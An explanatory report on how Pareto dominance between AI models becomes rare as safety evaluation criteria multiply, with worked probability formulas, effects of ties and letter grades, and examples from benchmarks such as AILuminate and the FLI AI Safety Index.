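# How Pareto dominance between AI models becomes rare as safety criteria multiply

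## What it means for one AI model to dominate another on safety

Developers and outside testers rarely judge an AI model's safety by a single number. They run several tests, which measure things such as how often the model helps with dangerous requests, refuses harmless ones by mistake, or states falsehoods. Pareto dominance is a very cautious way to compare two models on these tests. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The idea is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. In economics, a change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safety comparison applies the same rule to tests instead of people. As more tests are added, it becomes harder for any model to dominate another.

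A *criterion* is one aspect of safety, scored so that higher is safer. A *suite* is a set of criteria on which the same models have scores. In a suite of $k$ criteria, models A and B have scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ on criterion $i$. A dominates B if $a_i \ge b_i$ for every $i$ and $a_i > b_i$ for at least one $i$.

Two models form a *comparable pair* if one dominates the other, and an *incomparable pair* if each beats the other on at least one criterion. Two models that tie on every criterion form neither kind of pair. Such ties seldom happen with precise percentages but can easily happen with letter grades. A model is *undominated* if no other model in the set dominates it.

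### Four invented models

The scores below are made up.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests (%) | Answering harmless requests (%) | Honesty (% of answers with no false claim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 90 | 80 |
| B | 92 | 90 | 74 |
| C | 88 | 98 | 78 |
| D | 85 | 88 | 70 |

The middle column, which may look like a measure of usefulness, is included because a model that refused every request would score a perfect 100 in the first column. Developers report the two measures separately. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic gave one result for how its model Claude Opus 5 handles harmful requests and another for how often it refuses benign ones.

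Four models make six pairs.

| Pair | Refusing | Answering | Honesty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | tie | A | comparable: A dominates B |
| A and C | A | C | A | incomparable |
| A and D | A | A | A | comparable: A dominates D |
| B and C | B | C | C | incomparable |
| B and D | B | B | B | comparable: B dominates D |
| C and D | C | C | C | comparable: C dominates D |

Four of the six pairs are comparable, so the *comparable share*, the fraction of pairs that are comparable, is two thirds. A and C are undominated.

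Mathematicians call an arrangement like this a partial order, an order that may leave some pairs unranked. Mesinga Mwafise's *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* surveys the subject and describes the Hasse diagram, the usual way to draw a partial order. For the invented models, the diagram would have A at the top left, a line down from A to B, and a line down from B to D at the bottom. C would sit on the right with a single line down to D. No line would connect C to A or B. A would also have no direct line to D, because dominance is transitive and the route through B already implies it. If A is at least as good as B on every criterion, and B is at least as good as D on every criterion, then A is at least as good as D on every criterion. A is also strictly better than D on any criterion where A strictly beats B or B strictly beats D.

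Some researchers would not say that A dominates B, because the two models tie on one criterion. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) require a strict win on every criterion, because someone who cares only about the tied criterion has no performance reason to discard either model. Under their rule, the invented table has three comparable pairs instead of four, and B joins A and C as an undominated model. The rest of this report uses the looser rule, which is standard.

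### What makes dominance attractive

Dominance can be judged without weighting the criteria. A beats B by 4 points on refusing and 6 on honesty and ties on answering harmless requests, so A has the higher weighted average whenever every criterion has some positive weight. The order of A and C depends on the weights. With equal weights, A averages 88.7 and C averages 88.0. If answering harmless requests gets half the weight and the other two criteria get a quarter each, C leads by 1.5 points.

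In policy analysis, the choice of weights can decide which option ranks first. British government guidance from 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, compares four policy options on four criteria. The leading option initially scores 85 points and the runner-up 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50 to 60 percent, and reducing two others to compensate, changes the scores to 82.5 and 83, which puts the runner-up ahead. The guidance allows analysts to drop an option that comes last on every criterion before discussing weights, since no weighting could rank it first.

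Dominance also doesn't need a common unit. It compares refusal with refusal and honesty with honesty, so no one has to decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other. In *COPA*, Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025) liken adding up criteria with different meanings to adding metres to grams. They also point out that lists of scores have no natural ranking from best to worst, so anyone who wants a full ranking has to supply one, knowingly or not.

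A related advantage is that dominance survives any rescaling that preserves the order of scores on a criterion. Suppose a tester scores models by how many times they have halved their failure rate, calculated as minus the base-2 logarithm of that rate. Going from 96 to 98 percent then counts as much as going from 80 to 90, because each step halves the failures. A now averages 3.43 and C 3.63, so a different model has the highest average even though no model's behaviour has changed. All four dominance relations remain the same because the rescaling preserves the order of scores in each column.

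Shan and colleagues make practical use of this property. People who compare chatbots usually pick the better of two answers, which doesn't directly measure a model's underlying quality. So the researchers replace each model's hidden quality on a criterion with its average chance of beating the other models on that criterion. They prove that this substitution preserves the models' order on every criterion, so the set of undominated models stays the same.

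The rescaling must keep different scores different, and rounding can make them equal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows the problem, though it grades nine companies in six domains and not individual models. Anthropic and OpenAI both get a C+ for risk assessment, and Anthropic's letter is at least as good as OpenAI's in the other five domains and better in four of them, so Anthropic dominates OpenAI on the letter grades. But the institute's web page for the same edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), puts OpenAI ahead on risk assessment and Anthropic ahead in the other five domains. The letters were presumably rounded from finer scores, and on those the two companies are incomparable.

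Other methods that avoid weights also have problems. Majority rule, under which model X beats model Y if it wins on more criteria, can produce cycles. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tested it on a public benchmark that records the accuracy, speed and answer length of older language models across 57 academic subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two criteria to one. When they searched over different triples of criteria, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

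Averaging each model's ranks removes the cycles, but adding a new model can then change the order of the existing ones. When the researchers added Llama-2 to a list of fifteen models, Claude 3 Opus dropped from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's scores had changed. They found such flips in 44 subjects. Dominance avoids both problems because it is transitive and depends only on the scores of the two models being compared.

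### The pairs it leaves unordered

Dominance, however, does not rank incomparable pairs. In the formal logic example, it avoids the cycle by leaving all three pairs of models unordered, which is consistent but of little help to someone who has to pick one.

Incomparable pairs turn up in ordinary safety testing. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that on cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have answered. Neither model dominates the other because each did better on one of the two criteria, though many people would call Sonnet 5's results an improvement.

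Two models can be incomparable without being equally safe. A model could lead by 40 points on nine criteria and trail by 0.1 points on the tenth, and the pair would still be incomparable. Dominance considers only which model scores better on each criterion, so it doesn't need units, but it also ignores the size of a lead.

A 2009 British government manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, recommends checking for dominated options as an early step but warns that "dominance is rare". It attributes this limitation to the fact that dominance assumes nothing about how much each criterion matters, which is also its main advantage.

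### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether dominance can rank a set of models can mean asking whether two particular models are comparable, how many models are undominated, or whether one model dominates all the rest. In the invented table, two thirds of the pairs are comparable, two models are undominated, and no model dominates all the others.

The share of comparable pairs does not determine whether one model dominates all the others. If one of ten models dominates the other nine, and those nine are all incomparable with one another, there is an overall winner but only 9 of the 45 pairs are comparable. If nine models can instead be ranked so that each dominates every model below it, and the tenth is incomparable with all of them, 36 of the 45 pairs are comparable but there is no overall winner.

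Every finite set of models has at least one undominated member, as *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) proves while comparing models on accuracy and efficiency. Consider a path that starts at any model and repeatedly moves to one that dominates the current model. Dominance is transitive, so the path can never return to a model it has left. Since the set is finite, the path must stop, and it can only stop at an undominated model. If there is exactly one undominated model, every path ends there, so that model dominates all the others. Because an undominated model always exists, finding one is notable only when there are no others.

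The number of undominated models on a leaderboard is a poor guide to how many pairs of models are comparable. Among 2,148 language models scored on six performance benchmarks and on the carbon emissions from running them, Javaloy and colleagues found 487 that were all incomparable with one another. But pairs among those 487 make up only about 5 percent of all pairs on the leaderboard, so the other 95 percent could be mostly comparable or mostly not.

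The choice of criteria can also change which systems are dominated. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) ranks 15 question-answering systems by dominance, putting the undominated ones in first place, removing them, putting the newly undominated ones in second place, and so on. On six human measures, such as usability and mental effort, eight systems share first place. On automatic scores, there is a single winner, but this result is somewhat artificial because the winning system consists of the dataset's own reference answers, and the automatic scores largely measure agreement with them. The paper also warns that when there are many scores relative to the number of systems, every system can end up in first place.

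Dominance only compares models with each other, so a model that dominates others may still be unsafe. Model A in the invented table dominates two of the other three models, yet it complies with 4 in every 100 harmful requests. If all four models were far worse but ranked the same on each criterion, Model A would still dominate the same two. In the Future of Life Institute's real letter grades, Anthropic dominates all eight other companies with a C+ overall and a D+ in existential safety. A dominated model, in turn, may be safe enough for its intended use.

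### What happens when the list grows

Suppose the testers add a fourth criterion to the invented table, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. A scores 60, B 55, C 50 and D 71. All three other models dominated D before, but none does now, because D has the highest score on the new criterion. Only A and B are still comparable, so the number of comparable pairs has fallen from four of six to one.

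If each of two models beats the other on at least one criterion, the pair is incomparable and stays so however many criteria are added. If one model dominates the other, a new criterion can end that dominance, but it can create dominance only between models with identical scores on all the existing criteria. *Multi-criteria analysis* advises analysts who find one option dominating all the others to ask whether the other options have some advantage that the criteria leave out, and an imaginative analyst can usually find one.

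The remaining question is how fast comparable pairs of models become rare as criteria are added, and what that rate depends on. If the criteria are independent, meaning that knowing which of two models wins on some of them doesn't help predict which wins on the others, each new criterion halves the chance that the pair is comparable. Finding out whether comparable pairs become rare that quickly in published safety evaluations requires counting them.

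## The chance that two models are ordered when criteria are independent

Suppose a tester picks two models at random from a large population and scores both on one criterion. If ties are impossible, one model scores higher, so the pair is comparable. Each model is equally likely to score higher because both were picked at random.

With a second criterion there are four possible outcomes. A can win both, B can win both, or they can win one each, which can happen in two ways. If the criteria are independent, all four outcomes are equally likely, and the pair is comparable in two of them. With three criteria there are eight equally likely outcomes, and one model sweeps the board in only two. In general, A wins all $k$ criteria with probability $2^{-k}$, and so does B. Both can't happen at once, so the chance that the pair is comparable is the sum:

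$$2^{-k} + 2^{-k} = 2^{1-k}$$

The exponent is $1-k$ and not $-k$ because the first criterion always puts one model ahead. Each of the other $k-1$ criteria must then favor that same model, and each does so with probability $1/2$.

| Independent criteria | Chance that a pair is comparable | One pair in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 16 |
| 9 | 0.39% | 256 |
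| 13 | 0.024% | 4,096 |

Some current suites are longer than that. The safety startup Gray Swan runs a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If those 17 benchmarks were independent and had no ties, one model would dominate the other in one pair out of 65,536.

*From Gaussian to stable and back* (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that one random point in $d$ dimensions is at or below another in every coordinate with probability $2^{-d}$. Among $n$ points, the average number of such ordered pairs is therefore $n(n-1)2^{-d}$. Dividing by the total number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, gives $2^{1-d}$ again, so the chance that two models are comparable is also the average share of comparable pairs in a whole set of models. Twenty models scored on nine independent criteria would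 have 0.74 comparable pairs on average, out of 190.

Search algorithms with several objectives face the same problem. They often use dominance to decide which candidate solutions to keep, and it becomes less useful for this as the number of objectives grows. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) measures this effect on artificial test problems, and also points out that a small change in the chance for one pair can have a large effect over many pairs. By the rule above, a tester who draws 100 separate pairs has a 68 percent chance of finding no comparable pair with nine criteria, and a 98 percent chance with thirteen.

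### Only the ranks matter

The derivation depends only on which model scores higher on each criterion. Refusal rates might cluster between 95 and 99.9 percent while honesty scores range from 30 to 90. Each of two models drawn at random would still have an even chance of scoring higher on each criterion, and half of all pairs would still be comparable on the two criteria together.

Dominance depends only on how models rank on each criterion, so a tester can replace each score with the percentage of the population that scores below it. If no two models tie, every criterion then has the same uniform distribution, whatever the distribution of the original scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this step to extend their results from uniform scores to any independent scores with continuous distributions, where exact ties have probability zero. *A phase transition for the probability of being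 a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2023) likewise finds that a random item's chance of being undominated is the same for every continuous distribution.

So redesigning a test to spread out the scores can't make more pairs of models comparable unless it also changes which model scores higher in some pairs.

### What the rule takes for granted

The two models must be drawn in the same way from one population. A tester can easily arrange this by picking a pair at random and tossing a coin to decide which to call A. Model A is then as likely as model B to do better on any given criterion, even if some models in the population are much safer than others.

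Independence is a much stronger requirement. If some developers put more work into safety than others, a model that wins on one criterion was probably trained more carefully, and so has a better than even chance of winning on the next. This correlation makes the share of comparable pairs fall more slowly as criteria are added, and real criteria are very likely correlated to some degree. In the Future of Life Institute's letter grades, Anthropic dominates all eight other companies across six domains. Under the rule for independent criteria, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of dominating any given one of them. Ties between letter grades explain part of the difference, but surely not all of it.

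The rule is best treated as a baseline for judging real data. It gives the share of model pairs that would be ordered if the criteria were independent.

### When one model is better overall

Now take two particular models, and suppose A is known to be the better one. Say it would win on a fraction $p$ of all the criteria that a tester might think of, and the tester picks $k$ of them at random from a very large pool. A wins them all with probability $p^k$ and B with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the pair is comparable with probability

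$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5$ this is the original rule. Any other value of $p$ gives a higher chance when there are at least two criteria.

| A's chance of winning each criterion | 5 criteria | 9 criteria | 13 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 0.39% | 0.024% |
| 70% | 17% | 4.0% | 0.97% |
| 90% | 59% | 39% | 25% |
| 99% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

A clear advantage for one model slows the decline a lot but doesn't stop it. The chance that the pair is comparable falls below half at seven criteria if one model has a 90 percent chance of winning each criterion, and at 69 criteria if it has a 99 percent chance.

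A's chance of winning can differ between criteria. Suppose A wins each of nine criteria with probability 99 percent and a tenth with probability 50 percent. The two models are comparable with probability 91 percent on the first nine criteria, but only 46 percent on all ten. Adding a criterion on which the models are evenly matched halves the probability that they are comparable, whatever A's chances on the other criteria.

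The chance can also fall below $2^{1-k}$ if the two models have opposite strengths. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning on refusing harmful requests and B has a 90 percent chance of winning on answering harmless ones, the pair is comparable with probability 18 percent, instead of the 50 percent given by the simple rule. This case is realistic because more caution tends to help with the first criterion and hurt with the second.

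### Adding ties

Published safety scores often tie. For example, iAfrica reports a 4.1 percent rate for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task.

Let $t$ be the probability that two randomly drawn models tie on a criterion, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for every criterion. A and B share the remaining probability equally, so each wins with probability $(1-t)/2$. A is at least as good as B if it wins or ties:

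$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

If results on different criteria are independent, A is at least as good on all $k$ of them with probability $\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^k$. But this includes the case where the models tie on everything, which has probability $t^k$ and doesn't count as dominance. Subtracting it leaves the probability that A dominates B. B has the same chance of dominating A, so the pair is comparable with probability

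$$2\left[\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^k - t^k\right]$$

The two models are identical on every criterion with probability $t^k$, and the pair is incomparable the rest of the time.

To check the formula on a small case, let $k = 2$ and $t = 1/3$, so that A wins, loses or ties with equal probability on each criterion. Of the nine equally likely results, A dominates in three (two wins, or a win and a tie in either order), B dominates in three, the models tie on both criteria in one, and each model wins one criterion in the other two. The models are therefore comparable in six of the nine results, as the formula predicts. Without ties, they would be comparable in half.

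Ties make comparable pairs more common under the definition used here, because a tie doesn't block dominance. Under the stricter definition that Shan and colleagues prefer, one model must win on every criterion, so the chance that two models are comparable is $2\left(\frac{1-t}{2}\right)^k$, and ties make comparable pairs rarer.

### Pass marks and grades

Ties are most common when scores can take only a few values, and the extreme case is a pass-or-fail criterion. If models pass with probability $q$, two models tie when both pass or both fail, so $t = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The table shows the formula's results for three pass rates and for a scale of five equally likely grades, where $t$ is one fifth.

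| Scoring | Criteria | Tie probability | Comparable | Identical | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, half of models pass | 10 | 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.1% | 88.8% |
| Pass/fail, 95% pass | 10 | 0.905 | 49.2% | 36.9% | 13.9% |
| Pass/fail, 99% pass | 10 | 0.980 | 17.3% | 81.9% | 0.8% |
| Five equally likely grades | 12 | 0.2 | 0.4% | almost 0 | 99.6% |

Without ties, ten independent criteria would leave only 0.2 percent of pairs comparable. Pass/fail scoring with a 50 percent pass rate raises this to 11 percent, about what four criteria without ties would give. (For pass/fail criteria, Jacobovic and Zuk derive a formula for the chance that one of $n$ random items is undominated. With two items it agrees with the one above.)

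With a 95 percent pass rate, the share of comparable pairs rises to 49.2 percent, but mostly because of a crude distinction between models with perfect records and all others. A model passes all ten criteria with probability 60 percent, and it then dominates any model that fails at least one. Such pairs make up 48.1 percent of all pairs. Dominance orders hardly any pairs in which both models have failed something.

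Raising the pass rate further eventually reduces the number of comparable pairs, because more pairs have identical results. With ten criteria, the comparable share peaks at about 53 percent, when roughly 93 percent of models pass each one. At a pass rate of 99 percent, almost no pairs are incomparable, but four in five are identical, so the results usually don't help a tester choose between two models.

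Scoring on a five-grade scale produces far fewer ties than pass/fail scoring. With twelve criteria graded this way, only 0.4 percent of pairs, or one in 230, are comparable. That is about nine times the share without ties.

### AILuminate's five grades

The industry association MLCommons runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate that scores chatbots this way. It grades each system Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent overall and in each of 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate and privacy.

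*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) grades AI systems mainly by comparing their violation rates with that of a reference system. The violation rate is the percentage of a system's responses that an automatic evaluator judges to violate the benchmark's standard. A system gets Very Good if its rate is at most half the reference rate, Good if it is at most one and a half times that rate, Fair if it is at most three times, and Poor if it is higher. Excellent requires a violation rate of 0.1 percent or less, regardless of the reference system's rate.

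MLCommons discarded the percentages because they are hard to interpret. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an early version of the benchmark, argues that readers can't tell from a figure such as 5 percent unsafe responses alone whether the risk is high or low. The working group considered dozens of ways to turn percentages into grades before combining a fixed cut-off for the best grade with a reference model for the others.

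The resulting grades can be very wide. In MLCommons' *Claude 3.5 Haiku 20241022 (API)*, a report on one of Anthropic's older models, Very Good for child sexual exploitation covers violation rates from 0.1 to 11.3 percent of responses. A system at 0.2 percent would tie with one at 11 percent, while systems at 11.2 and 11.4 percent would get different grades. For hate, Very Good ends at 5.6 percent. MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)* uses the same boundaries. The number of systems that share a grade matters for dominance, but differences in boundaries between hazards don't, because dominance needs no common unit.

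The figure of 0.4 percent for twelve criteria assumes that all five grades are equally likely, which produces the fewest ties. AILuminate's grades are more bunched. The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* list overall grades for 15 systems: four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. No system got Excellent. By this report's count, 35 of the 105 pairs tie, or one third. A trial version of the benchmark in Chinese lists 15 anonymous systems, with three at Very Good, ten at Good and two at Fair, so 49 of the 105 pairs tie.

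If grades on the 12 hazards were independent and tied as often as these overall grades do, 1.5 percent of pairs would be comparable at the English tie rate and 4.8 percent at the Chinese one. Both figures are rough, since hazard grades may tie more or less often than overall grades. The true share is probably much higher, because a system that handles one hazard well is likely to handle others well too. Even so, raising only the tie rate, from one fifth to just under a half, makes comparable pairs about eleven times as common.

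Grading against a reference also undermines an advantage of dominance, which is that it depends only on the two models being compared. MLCommons builds its reference from the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and takes the worse of their two scores. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time. Suppose two systems have violation rates of 9 and 11 percent on a hazard and the reference has 22.5 percent. Both get Very Good. If better small models bring the reference down to 20 percent, the cut-off for Very Good falls to 10 percent and the second system drops to Good. That could create or destroy dominance between the two systems, although neither has changed.

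### Comparisons that come from discarding information

Rounding scores or sorting them into grades never adds incomparable pairs and often removes them. Coarser scoring can only merge different scores, not reverse their order, so if A scored at least as high as B on every criterion before, it still does afterwards. A comparable pair therefore either stays comparable in the same direction or becomes identical. An incomparable pair may stay incomparable, become identical, or change so that one model dominates the other.

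Jacobovic and Zuk prove a related result for larger sets. Making scores coarser never raises the chance that an item is what they call a strong maximum, meaning that no other item is at least as good on every coordinate. This isn't true of undominated items in the sense used here, because coarser scores can also make a dominated item equal to the one that dominated it.

When coarser scoring makes a pair comparable, the choice of cut-offs can decide which model comes out ahead. In the invented table, B scored 92 on refusing, 90 on answering and 74 on honesty, while C scored 88, 98 and 78, so they are incomparable. If a tester only records whether each model passes marks of 90, 90 and 70, B passes everything and C fails on refusing, so B dominates C. With pass marks of 85, 90 and 75, C passes everything and B fails on honesty, so C dominates B. Neither set of marks looks unreasonable. A pass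 mark is easy to defend if differences on the same side of it don't matter, but someone has to argue for that on each criterion, and avoiding such judgements was much of the reason for using dominance.

Ordinary rounding has the same effect on real scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports six models' scores on the five tests in a Stanford University safety suite, on a scale from 0 to 1 with two decimal places. By this report's count, ten of the 15 pairs are incomparable. Rounding the scores to one decimal place, with halves rounded up, leaves only one incomparable pair, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-5 then has 1.0 on every test and dominates the other five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat it on two tests before the rounding, by 1.00 to 0.99 and by 0.99 to 0.97.

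The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, which can create ties. On these scores, GPT-5 dominates Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-4 and R1, each time tying on one test and winning the other four. It ties with Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 at 0.97 on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, and with R1 at 0.97 on BBQ, a test of social bias. If a third decimal place broke these ties at random, each dominance relation would have an even chance of surviving.

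Ties also occur when a test is saturated, meaning that most models score at or near the maximum. In the same table, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both score 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, and three of the other four models score at least 0.97. Only harder prompts, not more decimal places, could separate two models that both answered every prompt safely.

Saturation can also make the length of a suite misleading. Each criterion multiplies the chance that A is at least as good as B everywhere by $(1+t)/2$. That factor is one half for a test without ties, but it rises to 1 for a test on which every model gets full marks. A suite of ten criteria, six of them completely saturated, therefore leaves the same share of pairs comparable as the other four would alone. That share is 12.5 percent if the four are independent and free of ties. Replacing the six saturated tests with harder ones that were also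 independent and free of ties would reduce it to 0.2 percent.

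## How many models stay undominated in a large set

A leaderboard usually has far more than two models on it. By the rule for independent criteria without ties, $n$ models scored on $k$ criteria have, on average, this many comparable pairs:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2^k}$$

On five criteria, a set of ten models has an average of 2.8 comparable pairs, in which one model dominates the other, and a set of a hundred has 309. These make up 6.25 percent of all pairs in both sets. Each new criterion halves the number of comparable pairs, while doubling the number of models roughly quadruples it.

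A model that dominates all the others is much rarer, because it must have the top score on every criterion. Some model tops the first criterion, and it tops the second with probability $1/n$, since every model is equally likely to do so. The same goes for each criterion after that, so the chance that one model is best on everything is $n^{1-k}$. For ten models, this is 1 in 100 with three criteria and 1 in 10,000 with five. A larger set makes an overall winner less likely, because that model must outscore more models.

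### The exact average

We can count the undominated models by first ranking all the models on the first criterion, from best to worst. The model in place $u$ scores higher on that criterion than every model behind it, so only the $u-1$ models ahead of it can dominate it. Whether any of them does depends on the remaining criteria.

With two criteria, the model ranked $u$th on the first is undominated if it has the best second score among the top $u$ models. That happens with probability $1/u$, so the average number of undominated models is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$. For four models, the average is 2.08.

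With three criteria, the model in place $u$ has to survive against the models ahead of it on two criteria. The first $u$ models have $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/u$ undominated members on those two criteria, on average, and each model is equally likely to be one of them. Dividing by $u$ gives the chance for any one model, and adding up the chances for four models gives

$$1 + \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac12\right) + \frac13\left(1+\frac12+\frac13\right) + \frac14\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14\right) \approx 2.88$$

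The four invented models had two undominated members on three criteria, somewhat fewer than this average. Repeating the step for every further criterion gives the general formula:

$$\sum_{1 \le i_1 \le i_2 \le \dots \le i_{k-1} \le n} \frac{1}{i_1 i_2 \cdots i_{k-1}}$$

For two models and three criteria, the allowed pairs of indices are (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), so the sum is $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75$. We can check this directly. One model dominates the other a quarter of the time, which leaves one undominated model instead of two, so the expected number is $2 - 1/4 = 1.75$.

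Writing out the sum is impractical for large sets, so Jacobovic and Zuk compute it one criterion at a time, much as above. They avoid another exact formula, whose terms alternate in sign, because it is numerically unstable.

### The logarithmic approximation

The exact sum goes back to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points*, where "admissible" means undominated. A much simpler expression approximates it when $n$ is very large:

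$$\frac{(\log n)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}$$

The logarithm is the natural one. Dropping the requirement that the indices increase shows roughly where the estimate comes from. The sum then factors into $k-1$ copies of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, each of which is close to $\log n$. The original sum includes only one of the $(k-1)!$ possible orders of any $k-1$ different indices.

Two papers credit the approximation to different people. *On the variance of the number of maxima in random vectors* (Bai, Chao and colleagues, 1998) credits Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel with both the approximation and the exact sum. *Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) credits Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel's 1966 paper with an integral from which the approximation follows. It says that Kuksa and Šor first derived the approximation for two and three criteria, and Berezovskii and Travkin for any number. At least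 six later papers derived similar results.

For a fixed list of criteria, the approximation implies that the share of undominated models approaches zero as the set grows, because any power of $\log n$ eventually grows more slowly than $n$. But the set may have to be very large before the share becomes small. Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2018), in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*, calculate that with ten independent criteria, an average of 94 out of 100 items are undominated, and 765 out of 1,000. The share falls to about 1 percent only when there are 100 million items.

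The table gives the average number of undominated models. The figures for ten criteria and 100 or 1,000 models come from Chen and colleagues, and the others were computed for this report.

| Criteria | 10 models | 100 models | 1,000 models | Approximation for 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 14.3 | 28.8 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 43.9 | 157 | 95 |
| 7 | 9.4 | 72.5 | 401 | 151 |
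| 10 | 9.9 | 94 | 765 | 99 |

The approximation is fairly accurate for two or three criteria but useless for ten. For 100 models and ten criteria, it gives fewer than three undominated models instead of 94. Its value also starts to fall as criteria are added, which the true average never does. With seven criteria, it stays more than 10% too low until the set has about $10^{17}$ members, so the exact sum is the better choice for AI models.

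### Where dominated models run out

As the list of criteria grows, the number of undominated models approaches $n$, and at some point no dominated models are left. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, show that this happens close to

$$k = 2\log_2 n$$

If $k$ falls further and further below this value as $n$ grows, the number of dominated models grows without limit. If $k$ rises further and further above it, the chance that any model is dominated goes to zero.

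The number of pairs of models grows roughly as $n^2$, and the chance that one given model dominates another is $2^{-k}$, so the expected number of dominance relations is about $n^2/2^k$. This equals 1 at the threshold, where $2^k = n^2$, or $k = 2\log_2 n$.

Ilienko and Jin also describe what happens at the threshold. When $k = 2\log_2 n + c$ for a fixed $c$, the number of dominated models tends to a Poisson distribution with mean $2^{-c}$. A Poisson distribution describes how many of a large number of rare, nearly independent events occur. If its mean is $m$, the probability that none occur is $e^{-m}$.

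| Criteria relative to the threshold | Average number of dominated models | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 below | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 below | 2 | 14% |
| at the threshold | 1 | 37% |
| 1 above | 0.5 | 61% |
| 3 above | 0.125 | 88% |
| 6 above | 0.016 | 98% |

A large set changes abruptly from almost certainly containing a dominated model to almost certainly containing none. The change takes about nine extra criteria, regardless of the size of the set.

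The proof is easiest above the threshold. Every dominated model belongs to at least one comparable pair, so there can't be more dominated models than comparable pairs. The average number of comparable pairs is $n(n-1)/2^k$. Above the threshold, this average goes to zero, and so does the chance that any model is dominated.

At the threshold, the average number of comparable pairs tends to $2^{-c}$, but a Poisson limit also requires the pairs to be almost independent. Pairs are independent unless they share a model, in which case they could cluster, since one excellent model might dominate many others. The chance that a given model dominates two given others is $3^{-k}$, because it has to be the best of the three on every criterion. The chance that two given models both dominate a third is also $3^{-k}$. The chance that three given models dominate one another in a given order is $6^{-k}$.

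The number of ways to choose three models grows like $n^3$. At the threshold, $3^{-k}$ shrinks slightly faster, like $n^{-3.17}$, so overlapping pairs disappear in the limit. Ilienko and Jin derive the Poisson distribution by putting these estimates into the Stein–Chen method, a standard error bound for counts of weakly dependent events.

For suites below the threshold, the proof works by adding criteria. If there are no ties, an added criterion can free a model from dominance but can't make an undominated model dominated. A short suite therefore has at least as many dominated models as any longer suite that extends it. If the short suite is extended to ten criteria below the threshold, the longer suite has about 1,000 dominated models, so the short suite has at least that many. The same argument works for 20 or 30 criteria below the threshold, where the count is higher, so the number of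 dominated models on the short suite has no limit.

For real sets of models, the threshold isn't very high.

| Models | Threshold, in independent criteria |
|---|---|
| 14 | 7.6 |
| 81 | 12.7 |
| 2,148 | 22.1 |

Doubling the number of models raises the threshold by only two criteria, so a tester trying to restore dominance by testing more models would need to double the set for every two criteria added to the suite.

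The Poisson limit is only rough for small sets, since the exponent 3.17 is only slightly above 3. For 14 models and eight independent criteria, it gives an average of 0.77 dominated models, while the exact sum gives 0.59. With either figure, such a set would quite often have no dominated model.

### Longer orderings disappear earlier

Bollobás and Brightwell (1995), in *Random high-dimensional orders*, had already found the $2\log_2 n$ threshold as part of a more general result. They asked when a random set contains a chain of $t$ items, each dominating the next, and found a sharp threshold at

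$$k = \frac{t}{\log t!}\,\log n$$

A chain of two is a comparable pair, and for $t = 2$ the formula gives $2\log n/\log 2 = 2\log_2 n$. The counting argument for pairs also works for longer chains. There are about $n^t$ ways to pick $t$ models in order, and on each criterion they come in that order with probability $1/t!$. Setting $n^t$ equal to $(t!)^k$ and solving for $k$ gives the formula.

Chains of three models, in which the first dominates the second and the second dominates the third, disappear at fewer criteria than comparable pairs do. Among 2,148 models, these chains run out at about 12.8 independent criteria, and comparable pairs run out at 22. Between those two thresholds, one model can still dominate another, but dominance can't rank three models in order. Chains of three run out at 7.4 criteria for 81 models and at 4.4 for 14 models.

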